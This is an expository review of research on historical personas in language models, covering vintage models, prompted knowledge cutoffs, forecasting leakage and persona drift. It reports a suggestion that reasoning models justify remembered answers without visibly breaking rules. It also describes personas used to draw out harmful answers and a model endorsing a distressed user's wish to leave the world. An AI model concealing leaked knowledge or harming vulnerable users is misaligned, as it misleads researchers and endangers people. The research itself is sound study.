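To test whether models were using the frames, Underwood and colleagues shuffled them so that GPT-5.4 answered each question from an inappropriate setting. Its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its cloze and knowledge scores fell by about 6 and 7 points, so the frames do matter. But GPT-5.4 with the wrong frame still scored well above Talkie with the right one, which means that much of a generation score depends on writing a coherent, relevant answer and has little to do with the person the model is supposed to be.

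When the researchers read the answers, they found that even the best models overplayed whatever in the period differs most from present-day norms. They put "thee" and "thou" in dialogue where no one would have said them, a habit critics call "Wardour Street" English after a London street once known for imitation antiques. They also made the women in their stories exaggeratedly pious.

A question about *The Theosophical Forum*, a religious periodical of 1903, shows a subtler fault. The question is what one can affirm about the fate of the soul after death. The authentic answer states flatly that the personality retreats into the germ from which the body grew. One distractor accurately summarizes celestial rest and reincarnation, but it begins "According to Theosophical doctrine", as an outsider would. A believer writing for fellow believers would not need to say whose doctrine it was.

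In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Benjamin Breen compares a poem by Talkie with one by GPT-5.5 from a similar prompt. GPT-5.5 wrote a strained imitation of the avant-garde, close to T. S. Eliot. Talkie wrote doggerel, which Breen thought much truer to the poetry that people actually printed before 1930. This is one reader's opinion of one pair of poems, but the contrast is what one would expect if modern models learn about the period mainly from what later generations chose to remember.

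The mixture account of personas predicts this error, since it holds that modern imitators of the period outweigh the period's own writers. But it also predicts that more capable models should keep caricaturing, whereas the generation score rose by 18 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and by another 28 to GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra scored no higher, which might reflect a ceiling or noise. The caricature has therefore shrunk a great deal without disappearing. Nobody has counted how often it occurs, and the evidence for it in frontier output is the researchers' own reading.

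Chronologic may also understate the problem, because the judge sees one answer at a time. A pious heroine is plausible in a novel of 1870. But if a third of the heroines in real novels were conspicuously pious and nine-tenths of a model's were, the judge could find each of the model's heroines plausible even though the collection greatly exaggerated how common such heroines were. Character is a disposition that holds across situations, so it has to be judged from many answers together. Likelihood scoring comes closer to testing it, which is one reason not to dismiss Talkie's lead on that measure.

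### Reflection or ignorance

Writing a convincing answer was harder for the models than recognizing one. The researchers showed each model its own answers that had scored below 0.5, each next to the authentic passage. Every reasoning model they tested chose the authentic passage more often than the 50% expected from guessing, at rates between 71% and 84%.

Models could sometimes explain the difference, too. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 had to find two impostors among four sentences about sleeves, supposedly from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s, and it identified both correctly. It recognized one as machine-written because that sentence named no fabric or cut of sleeve and ended by praising the "light and graceful effect". The real fashion copy listed piqué, nainsook and Valenciennes lace, with no closing praise. The other impostor was a genuine sentence from some decades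 earlier. Underwood and colleagues find such explanations "slightly theatrical and Holmesian".

This leads them to suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from making models more reflective about their own imitations, and not from keeping them ignorant. That suggestion contradicts the idea behind vintage models. They appeal to Hans-Georg Gadamer, a twentieth-century German philosopher of interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer*, he denied that anyone understands the past by stepping out of the present and reconstructing an author's experience. He thought everyone starts from a horizon, a background of assumptions that their own history has given them. These assumptions make a text intelligible, and reading the text can expose and revise them. Gadamer called the result a fusion of horizons. He was criticizing, among others,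 the tradition of Leopold von Ranke, after whom Göttlich and colleagues named their data-restricted models.

Gadamer's argument supports using a well-informed model to interpret the past, but it gives much less support to using one as a stand-in for the people of the past. A fusion of horizons changes both sides, so it produces a new understanding rather than the opinion of 1876. That may serve a student well who wants to know what a Quaker periodical would have made of a question. But a psychologist who wants simulated test subjects, as in *Time Machine Experiments*, needs responses that keep the period's blind spots, and an interpreter who has reflected on those blind spots is unsuitable. Underwood and colleagues would answer that vintage models have the same problem, because they must lose some of their purity before they can talk to anyone alive today. Claude, for example, helped shape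 how Talkie converses.

Gadamer also doubted the power of reflection, and rejected the Hegelian hope that a thinker could make his own situation completely transparent to himself. Similarly, a model can only correct the pastiche it notices. The experiment tests only whether a model prefers a real passage to an imitation beside it, which is much easier than spotting the fault in a draft with nothing to compare it to. The researchers also only guess that reasoning caused the improvement since GPT-4o, because OpenAI changed many other things between those models. Running a single model with and without time to revise its drafts would be a more direct test.

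The free-generation scores don't show that ignorance is a handicap either, because Talkie is a weak model by current standards. Luo and colleagues found that it needs 13 billion parameters to match GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.55 billion, on a test of common sense, though the test was in modern English, which probably lowered its score. The chat version also scored low on their test of following instructions. Talkie is a small non-profit project and GPT-6 Astra had an enormous budget, so what each knows about the twentieth century is only a minor part of the difference between them.

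Using a Claude model as the judge may also bias the results, though the direction is unclear. The judge may share other modern models' ideas of how the 1870s sounded and so overlook their clichés. But Talkie's developers used a Claude model to score its answers during post-training, so Talkie was trained to write answers that Claude models rate highly. The researchers left Anthropic's models out of the rankings because the judge would be scoring models from its own family. Period wording seems to affect the verdicts strongly, since distractors that merely reversed the meaning of the authentic passage beat the models' own answers 44% of the time.

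A free-generation score for Talkie's matched twin, which appears only in the likelihood results, would settle more than any of this. The twin would need the same post-training as Talkie and would have to answer the same questions with the same frames. If the twin scored higher, knowing what came later would look harmless or even useful, at least at that size. If Talkie scored higher, the frontier models would appear to lead because of scale and better training, despite what they know.

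## Modern models told to ignore what they know

When a model plays someone who lacks a piece of knowledge, that knowledge can still affect its answers in two ways. In direct recall, the model states the fact, as when a model playing a Londoner of 1913 gives the date of the Armistice. In indirect influence, the fact never appears in the answer but shifts a forecast, a rating or an opinion. Prompts have become fairly good at preventing direct recall, but they do much less to prevent indirect influence, which a reader usually can't see in any single answer.

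### Harry Potter in his first year

An early test, *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024), placed 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Hunger Games*, at particular moments in their stories and generated 10,895 interview questions. About 27% concern the character's future, as when a first-year Harry is asked who his wife is. The rest test the past: events the character witnessed, events they missed, and general knowledge of the story so far. Some of the general questions, such as how Harry came to join Slytherin, have a false premise.

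The system prompt included an instruction not to mention anything later than the chosen moment. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o's answers fitted the story for 90% of the questions about witnessed events, 74% of those about missed events, and only 46% of those about the future. Asking GPT-4 Turbo, a related model, to think step by step raised its score on questions about the future only from 46.5% to 48.5%. Giving it relevant passages from anywhere in the books lowered the score to 33.5%.

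Ahn and colleagues proposed a method called Narrative-Experts, in which the model works out which book and chapter a question concerns before it answers as the character. If the scene lies in the character's future, the system adds a warning not to answer. Otherwise, a second step checks whether the character was present. With this method, GPT-4o's score on future questions rose to 94.5%, but its score on witnessed events fell from 90% to 83% because the checks sometimes misjudged a scene. So GPT-4o could usually tell that a question was about the future, but often failed to act on this while speaking as Harry.

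Some of the original failures may not have been leaks. About half of the future questions describe the event they ask about, for example by asking Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts. A model trained without the novels might accept the premise and fail too, and testing one would show how often that happens.

Newer models are much more consistent about modern objects that their characters could not know. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters such as Shakespeare and asked whether he knew what a smartphone was. A separate question asked what he did when his smartphone battery died and offered five answers, one of which was to decline. GPT-4o denied knowing the modern thing but failed to decline the question about it in 65% of cases, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

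The improvement did not extend to questions about other people's lives. A model playing Shakespeare may deny knowing Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly say who taught her to play. GPT-5.5 answered such questions when it should have declined 87.8% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 78.0% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave the true fact in 519 of its about 640 failures, compared with only 60 of roughly 570 for GPT-4o, which mostly picked wrong answers. The quiz format may have encouraged correct answers, since a list of options may prompt a model to find the right one.

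### Telling a model that it is 2018

A prompted knowledge cutoff is an instruction to answer as if nothing after a certain date were known. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests such instructions on three kinds of question. The first is about facts, such as who is president of the United States, with a cutoff in 2022. The second is about the meanings of words. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The third is about the consequences of later events. With a cutoff in 2018, the correct answer is that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody yet knew of the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

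Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the instruction succeeded on about 82.5% of the factual questions and 70.0% of the word meanings, but only 19.2% of the consequences. The question about the Olympics doesn't mention the pandemic, so nothing in it signals that the model has something to set aside. Two reasoning models did much better on these questions. These are the success rates in percent for one of the two prompts tested:

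| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 74.6 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6 | 57.8 | 15.2 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1 | 66.7 | 72.3 |

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, reused the questions about consequences with the same prompt, but kept only those that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. GPT-4o changed its answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% in the original test. By the stricter standard of giving the answer that fitted the cutoff, it succeeded 50.5% of the time, or 66.4% when it first restated its cutoff and then recalled a relevant fact with its date.

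Asai and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, using cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The model answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the two recall steps. However, the correct answer was "no" at every cutoff, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The recall steps may have raised the score partly by making the model more likely to answer "no" to any question.

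*ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, shows why this kind of test needs a baseline. On one set of questions, all 16 models gave only the old facts 80–100% of the time when the system prompt set a date before the reform. But 12 of them did so 89–100% of the time with no date set. A model can appear to follow a cutoff because it would have given the old answer anyway.

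### Forecasting inflation for June 2023

In a backtest, researchers test a forecasting method on past events as if they had not happened yet. Lookahead bias is the error that arises when the method uses information from after the forecast date.

Suppose an economist on 31 May 2023 has to predict US inflation for June. The latest published figure, for April, is 4.9%. Inflation has been falling, so the economist expects a lower figure but can't know how much lower. The June figure turned out to be 3.0%. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models this question with a choice of 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% or 3.4%. The model could pick each number either as an outcome it already knew or as a prediction. One version of the prompt began "Assume that today is May 31, 2023." A model that "predicts" 3.0% may have reasoned well or remembered the figure.

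We can't tell which from one answer, so Qian and colleagues collected 2,226 facts about prices, interest rates and the like. They scored accuracy on 1,340 of them, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when simply asked for the value. When asked for a prediction, it claimed to know the outcome 39% of the time if the prompt gave no cutoff date and 1% of the time if it gave one. The instruction changed how GPT-5 described its own knowledge but hardly changed its accuracy, which should have dropped sharply if GPT-5 had been answering like someone whose knowledge ended on that date.

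Even a partial leak can distort a backtest. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the leaked forecast as a mixture,

P = (1 − *w*)·H + *w*·Y,

where H is the probability an honest forecaster would give, Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *w* is the strength of the leak. The Brier score of a single forecast is then

(P − Y)² = (1 − *w*)²·(H − Y)².

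Suppose an honest forecaster gives a 20% chance that June inflation will be 3.1% or less. It was, so the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A leak of half strength moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 60%, and lowers the score to 0.16, which removes three quarters of the error. A 60% forecast also doesn't look like it came from someone who had seen the answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how much of the advantage of knowing later events is removed by telling a model to ignore them. They gave nine models questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. About 200 had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and about 275 after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections get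 so much coverage. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with average scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

Some of the remaining gap may come from models knowing less background about events long after their cutoffs, rather than from remembered outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 relative to human forecasters. Li and colleagues found a similar gap of 0.064 for ordinary models after the instruction, and a somewhat larger one of 0.086 for reasoning models.

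Li and colleagues have better evidence of leakage in when the errors rise. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. Background knowledge should become outdated gradually, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. They show this for only two models, with scores averaged by quarter, but a jump at each model's cutoff is hard to explain without leakage.

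### Models with yearly cutoffs

Another way to isolate lookahead bias is to train a family of models that differ only in their cutoffs. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained a small model for each year from 2011 to 2022, using news and Wikipedia as it stood at the end of that year. They also tried training the 2022 model further on text from an earlier period, which takes less compute. For periods before the pandemic, these retrained models gave the word "COVID-19" a much higher probability than the properly restricted models did. They also gave a higher probability to the names of national leaders two years before those leaders took office.

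Such knowledge can affect a forecast without being stated in it. Drinkall and colleagues give the example of a model that associates "Enron" with "bankrupt". Such a model might rate a cheerful headline about Enron from 2000 as bad news, even with no mention of the collapse in its output.

*DatedGPT* measures the effect of later knowledge using twelve models, each with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers scored every headline twice, once with a model whose data ended before the headline's year and once with the 2024 model, and used the difference to predict the share price. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with an extra return of 26.4 basis points the next day. The models had the same design and about the same amount of training text, so the extra return probably came from the later text.

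Small models of this kind can show that lookahead bias exists, but they can't replace a frontier model. Qian and colleagues found that three such families did little better than guessing on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. As with TimeCapsuleLLM, we therefore can't learn much about how well the cutoff works from their failure on later facts.

### Opinions about things a persona has never heard of

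Market researchers now ask models to play survey respondents, some of whom are supposed not to know the product. If the model's knowledge of the product leaks into its answers, the leak is harder to detect than in a forecast, because an opinion has no correct answer. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings of real but obscure items with ratings of invented ones that have similar names, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, and the non-existent "Psyllyer humb".

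In 96 questions to each of two models, personas whose prompts said they had never heard of a real item never claimed to know it. But across five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families, personas given the same instruction rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than their invented twins, on a scale from 1 to 7. For items with a bad reputation, the average difference was almost zero, but personas rated harmful household chemicals 0.57 points below their twins and disreputable brands 0.63 points above.

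The result is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk still knows what a husk is, and might well prefer it to a humb. The researchers matched the names for length and spelling patterns, but acknowledge that the match was imperfect. Wording is also hard to rule out for the chemicals, since a dangerous substance may have a dangerous-sounding name. Asking people who really don't know the items would show how much of the difference comes from the names alone.

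If the effect is real, it could bias historical personas. For example, a persona from 1913 might judge a politician too harshly because he later became notorious, even if it never mentions anything he went on to do.

### Hiding a fact requires using it

A model told to ignore later facts still has them in its weights, and it has to use that knowledge to recognize what to ignore. If a question asks directly about a later fact, the model may only need to recognize the fact and decline to answer. A question about the Tokyo Olympics requires more, because the model has to notice that the pandemic, which the question never mentions, changed the date, and then work out what would have happened otherwise.

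Forecasts are harder still. Someone who doesn't know the future should average over the ways things might go:

P(*y* | past) = Σ_f P(*f* | past) · P(*y* | past, *f*),

where *f* stands for a possible future and *y* for an answer. A model that has learned the actual future has to give the other futures back the weight they had at the time. For June 2023, it has to take inflation of 3.4% as seriously as people did that May, although it has read many times that the figure was 3.0%. Nothing in an ordinary instruction shows the model how.

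In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) studied a simpler case, in which the hidden fact is in the model's input. For example, a game character who speaks no Spanish overhears someone say in Spanish where a mirror is hidden, and a companion asks the character what the speaker said. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact. Zhang measured leakage as the share of replies that used the scene's own fact minus the share that used the twin's, which cancels out lucky guesses.

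Across 11 models with public weights, leakage was 67 percentage points for speech in a foreign language and 72 points for speech out of earshot. Yet when asked directly, most of these models correctly said what the character could hear and understand. One character reported that the speakers were "talking about some envelope", said it couldn't understand a word, and then gave the envelope's location.

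Five of the six commercial models rarely leaked, so models can learn to stay within such a boundary. But this sometimes depended on incidental features of the prompt. When Zhang changed the layout of the scene, the character description and two other features together, leakage rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Replacing the hidden event with only what the character could observe brought leakage to zero in the models with public weights. This is a data restriction applied to the input, and a game developer can do it easily because the program records who heard what. Nobody has such a record for what a model learned in pretraining.

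### Whether reasoning helps

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models ignore what they know. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 handled the consequences of later events much better than ordinary models. With more reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's leakage of foreign speech fell from 26 to 3 points. But when Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step about consequences, its success rate fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the reasoning brought up later facts the model was supposed to ignore. For most of the public models that Zhang tested, reasoning made little difference.

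In the forecasting study, the three reasoning models had larger remaining gaps than the ordinary models. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had taught them to justify remembered answers without visibly breaking the rules. A simpler explanation is that they remembered more outcomes. Reasoning may also help most when there is one identifiable thing to exclude, such as the pandemic or a Spanish sentence, and less when a forecast can draw on many scattered memories. No study has separated these possibilities. The newest model tested was GPT-5.1, so the results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

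The written reasoning rarely revealed the leak. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check it for facts from after the cutoff, and 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations passed, as did 98.2% of the other models'. In a sample of 36, human checkers agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time. Some exceptions were blatant. For example, when asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified, and gave a probability of 100%.

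More often, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of leakage. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires were rare, suggested 10–20% as a starting point, and settled on 4%. Li and colleagues think the model was justifying an answer it already had. They may be right, but a sensible forecaster with no hindsight could have written the same thing, so this kind of leakage can be detected only in scores over many questions.

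*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that splits a forecast's explanation into separate claims, dates each one, and has the model rewrite the forecast if any claim is too late. This should catch the claim about the Hungarian parliament. It is less clear that it would change the 4% forecast, because every claim in that explanation was acceptable.

### Actors and historians

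One reply is that it seems unfair to expect a model to set aside what it knows completely, since no human expert can. People still manage well with hindsight. An actor playing Julius Caesar knows about the assassination and still goes to the Senate. Historians know how the crises they write about ended, and many of them still give a good account of what people feared at the time. Psychologists have found that people, too, struggle to set aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less, which they call the curse of knowledge, the term Zhang borrowed.

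For many uses, the reply is good enough. Ahn and colleagues wanted characters who stay in their moment so readers could enjoy the story, avoid spoilers and write fan fiction. Only a visible slip would undermine those aims. The same is true of most games and classroom conversations. A historian who wants suggestions about how a periodical of 1870 might have answered a question can check them against the sources. In all these cases, a well-prompted frontier model is probably the better choice because it writes far better than any model trained only on old text.

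Like Gadamer's argument, the reply fails when researchers treat the answers as data about people who lacked the knowledge. An actor who has already read the inflation figures can't provide a fair test of a forecasting method, however well he plays an economist. In its case for Talkie, *Time Machine Experiments* cites the difficulty of prompting a model to ignore causally related knowledge. Simulated surveys have the same problem. Colleagues can dispute one historian's hindsight, but when one model plays a thousand respondents, they all share the same hindsight, so a larger sample doesn't average it out.

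## Persona drift in long conversations

Most tests of prompted ignorance ask a question and score the answer, but a persona that starts well can still weaken over a long conversation. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for two different changes. A prompted persona can slide back to the assistant character, as when a model playing a vampire ends up writing in a polite, instructional style. The assistant character can also slide into something else, as when a chatbot that began by offering practical help promises a lonely user that it will stay forever. The assistant character looks stable in the first case and unstable in the second, though both sometimes occur in the same model.

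### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced an early benchmark for drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a model different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" and an instruction to be joyful, and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. Afterward, they replaced the partner's message at each round with a test question and had a short program score the reply, for example by estimating how likely it was to be French. They kept the test answers out of the conversation so that testing would not affect it.

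In a test of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as each conversation went on, and gradually began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its adherence to its prompt still fell by about 10%. Both models are long obsolete. The design also doesn't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the partner. A model talking to a relentlessly joyful partner, for example, might change because of the partner.

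Li and colleagues suggested an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, and π is the share that falls on the system prompt. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it once the context reached 1,000 tokens and 5% at 2,000, regardless of whether the user or the model wrote the other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, π instead stayed fairly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. The researchers then replaced π with π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. This kept the model closer to its prompt but somewhat lowered its score on a test of general knowledge.

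Li and colleagues rightly call this explanation a hypothesis, because strengthening the prompt could reduce drift whatever its cause, and repeating the prompt worked about as well in some settings. A more recent summary in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds two possible causes: competing material in the conversation and the model's trained habit of pleasing the user.

### Back to the default

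Later studies removed the second chatbot. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used fixed lists of user messages to run conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character. In the rest, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions after each cut.

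The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted help. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers the same model gave with no persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished the persona from the default fell by 41%. At first, models in character were more willing to answer dangerous questions, but they later refused more of them, so some of the assistant's values returned along with its manner. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some. Every conversation fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the prompt was always available.

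In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) measured the return to default behavior in more detail. They wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each and replayed them to three models under a sarcastic prompt, a cold and impersonal prompt, and no persona prompt. Another model, calibrated on human ratings, scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. The table gives the average distance between the persona's scores and the same model's scores without a persona prompt, at the same point in the same script.

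| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini lost around 60% of their sarcasm, and Gemini lost 4%. All three became warmer under the cold prompt. Gemini was the only one to accept an openly harmful persona, which it did in all 100 trials, while GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode it in all 100. Gemini's post-training may have discouraged rudeness less, but three models are too few to establish that.

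Two features of the design may exaggerate the drift. The software used a sliding window to handle long conversations, so a model's early sarcastic replies may have fallen outside the window. The scripts also followed a plot, and a model might reasonably drop the sarcasm as a user's troubles got worse. Drift was more than twice as large in conversations about money, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment. All three models are also old now.

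Some evidence suggests that the Assistant partly remains when a model role-plays a persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) breaks a model's internal activity into separate features and compares role-play with storytelling. Four role-played personas kept a substantial core of features associated with the Assistant, including some tied to its identity, while characters in stories lacked that core. If this holds more widely, a model playing a Londoner of 1913 would need to change little to drift back to the Assistant. Asking it to write a story about the Londoner instead might produce less drift, but that would need testing.

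### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the activations of three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. Those at one layer can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The researchers first had each model play 275 roles, from *consultant* and *bard* to *ghost* and *hive*. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers, then used another model to discard the answers that didn't show the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and over ordinary answers to get one for the default assistant.

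They then looked for the direction in which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and similar roles at the other, and the default assistant sat close to the second end. On the other main directions, it sat nearer the middle. They therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

*v* = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the roles).

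The projection of an activation *h* onto this axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment. To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added multiples of *v* to the activations or subtracted them. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said that it was born in São Paulo. With stronger pushes, models often became mystical and poetic.

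### Which conversations move a model

To see how models move without such interference, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the users for up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Demands for a distinctive literary voice also moved them away from it.

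The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. So a model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. This largely explains why models drift both toward and away from the assistant persona. Requests for practical help move them toward it, and fictional personas faded fastest when users asked for recipes and travel plans. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life move them away from it.

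In one conversation, the user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for explanations raised it. After enough explanations, Qwen returned to the assistant range. It had complied with every earlier harmful request, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

A model's distance from the assistant is not enough to identify the character it has taken on. The *angel* and *demon* roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Across many roles, distance correlated only moderately with harm (0.39 to 0.52), although models near the assistant very rarely gave harmful answers.

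### Limiting the movement

Activation capping prevents the projection from falling below a chosen threshold τ. At several layers, the software replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 7, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3*v* and the projection becomes 10.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers. The best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. They chose these settings from many by comparing the same kinds of scores, so the true reduction is probably a little smaller. They also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama had gradually come to claim a special bond with a distressed user, and then endorsed the user's wish to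 leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

The results may not carry over to frontier models, since the three models were much smaller and did not use extended reasoning. The users were also simulated, and a single straight line is unlikely to capture a whole character.

### Whether the axis exists before post-training

Lu and colleagues then applied the axis from post-trained models to base models, which they had continue openings such as "My job is to". When they steered the base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. They also ran the role-played answers through Gemma's base model and found nearly the same main directions as in the post-trained version.

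They conclude that the axis comes mostly from helpful human characters in the pretraining data, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. This fits the simulator account, in which post-training selects an existing character. However, both base models date from 2024, when the web already contained plenty of chatbot text, so some of the axis's seemingly human traits could have come from earlier AI assistants.

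A vintage base model would provide a cleaner test. If the main direction in Talkie's activations also ran from ghosts and prophets to clerks and schoolmasters, the helpful end could not have come from modern assistants. The amount of training data may matter too. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that an assistant vector was about half as long in languages with little training data as in those with a lot (8.85 compared with 17.47). The assistant character may therefore be weaker where a model has learned less, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

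### Assistants at work, and on their own

Lu and colleagues' models stayed in character during coding sessions, but much longer sessions can change how an assistant talks. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some thousands of steps long. At various points they copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. A model asked for its favourite programming language might name Python after a long session, but would say it had no preferences after filler text of the same length.

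Seventeen of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after one representative session than after filler, on a scale from 0 to 3 where 3 is fully assistant-like. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 lower, and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a September 2026 extension, the drop was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, close to zero for GPT-6, and in between for Claude Fable 5.1, so newer models are not always steadier.

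The size of the effect depends heavily on which model scores it. Across the full collection, five judge models disagreed even on whether the average shift was up or down. The shift was present at the first checkpoint and did not grow, and an unrelated coding session produced a similar one. This looks more like a change of tone in a work setting than a gradual loss of character. The models still described themselves as AIs. In the comparison of 23 models, all of them had read a transcript written by Claude, so the non-Claude models may have picked up some of Claude's manner.

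In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns. Each model converged on its own characteristic style and content, largely regardless of topic. When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku shifted its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, and GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its partners' habits.

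Ko and Geiping also recount Anthropic's finding that in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to strings of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. If so, the assistant's own traits were enough to produce the strange ending, without a second character taking over.

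### Surviving fifty turns

Suppose that a persona breaks with probability 0.02 at every turn, whatever has happened before. The probability that it survives 50 turns is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Half of such personas would break by turn 35, so a failure rate that looks negligible in tests of single answers would break the persona in most long conversations.

The risk need not be constant. If *h*(*u*) is the probability of breaking at turn *u* for a persona that has lasted until then, the probability of surviving *t* turns is

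S(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) · (1 − *h*(2)) · … · (1 − *h*(*t*)).

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, measured how such a risk changes. They offered models a marshmallow at once or a larger reward for waiting 20 steps, and ran the game 84,540 times. They report that 17.6% gave in. A constant risk of about 1% per step would produce that total, but 6.2% gave in at the start, so the risk was not constant.

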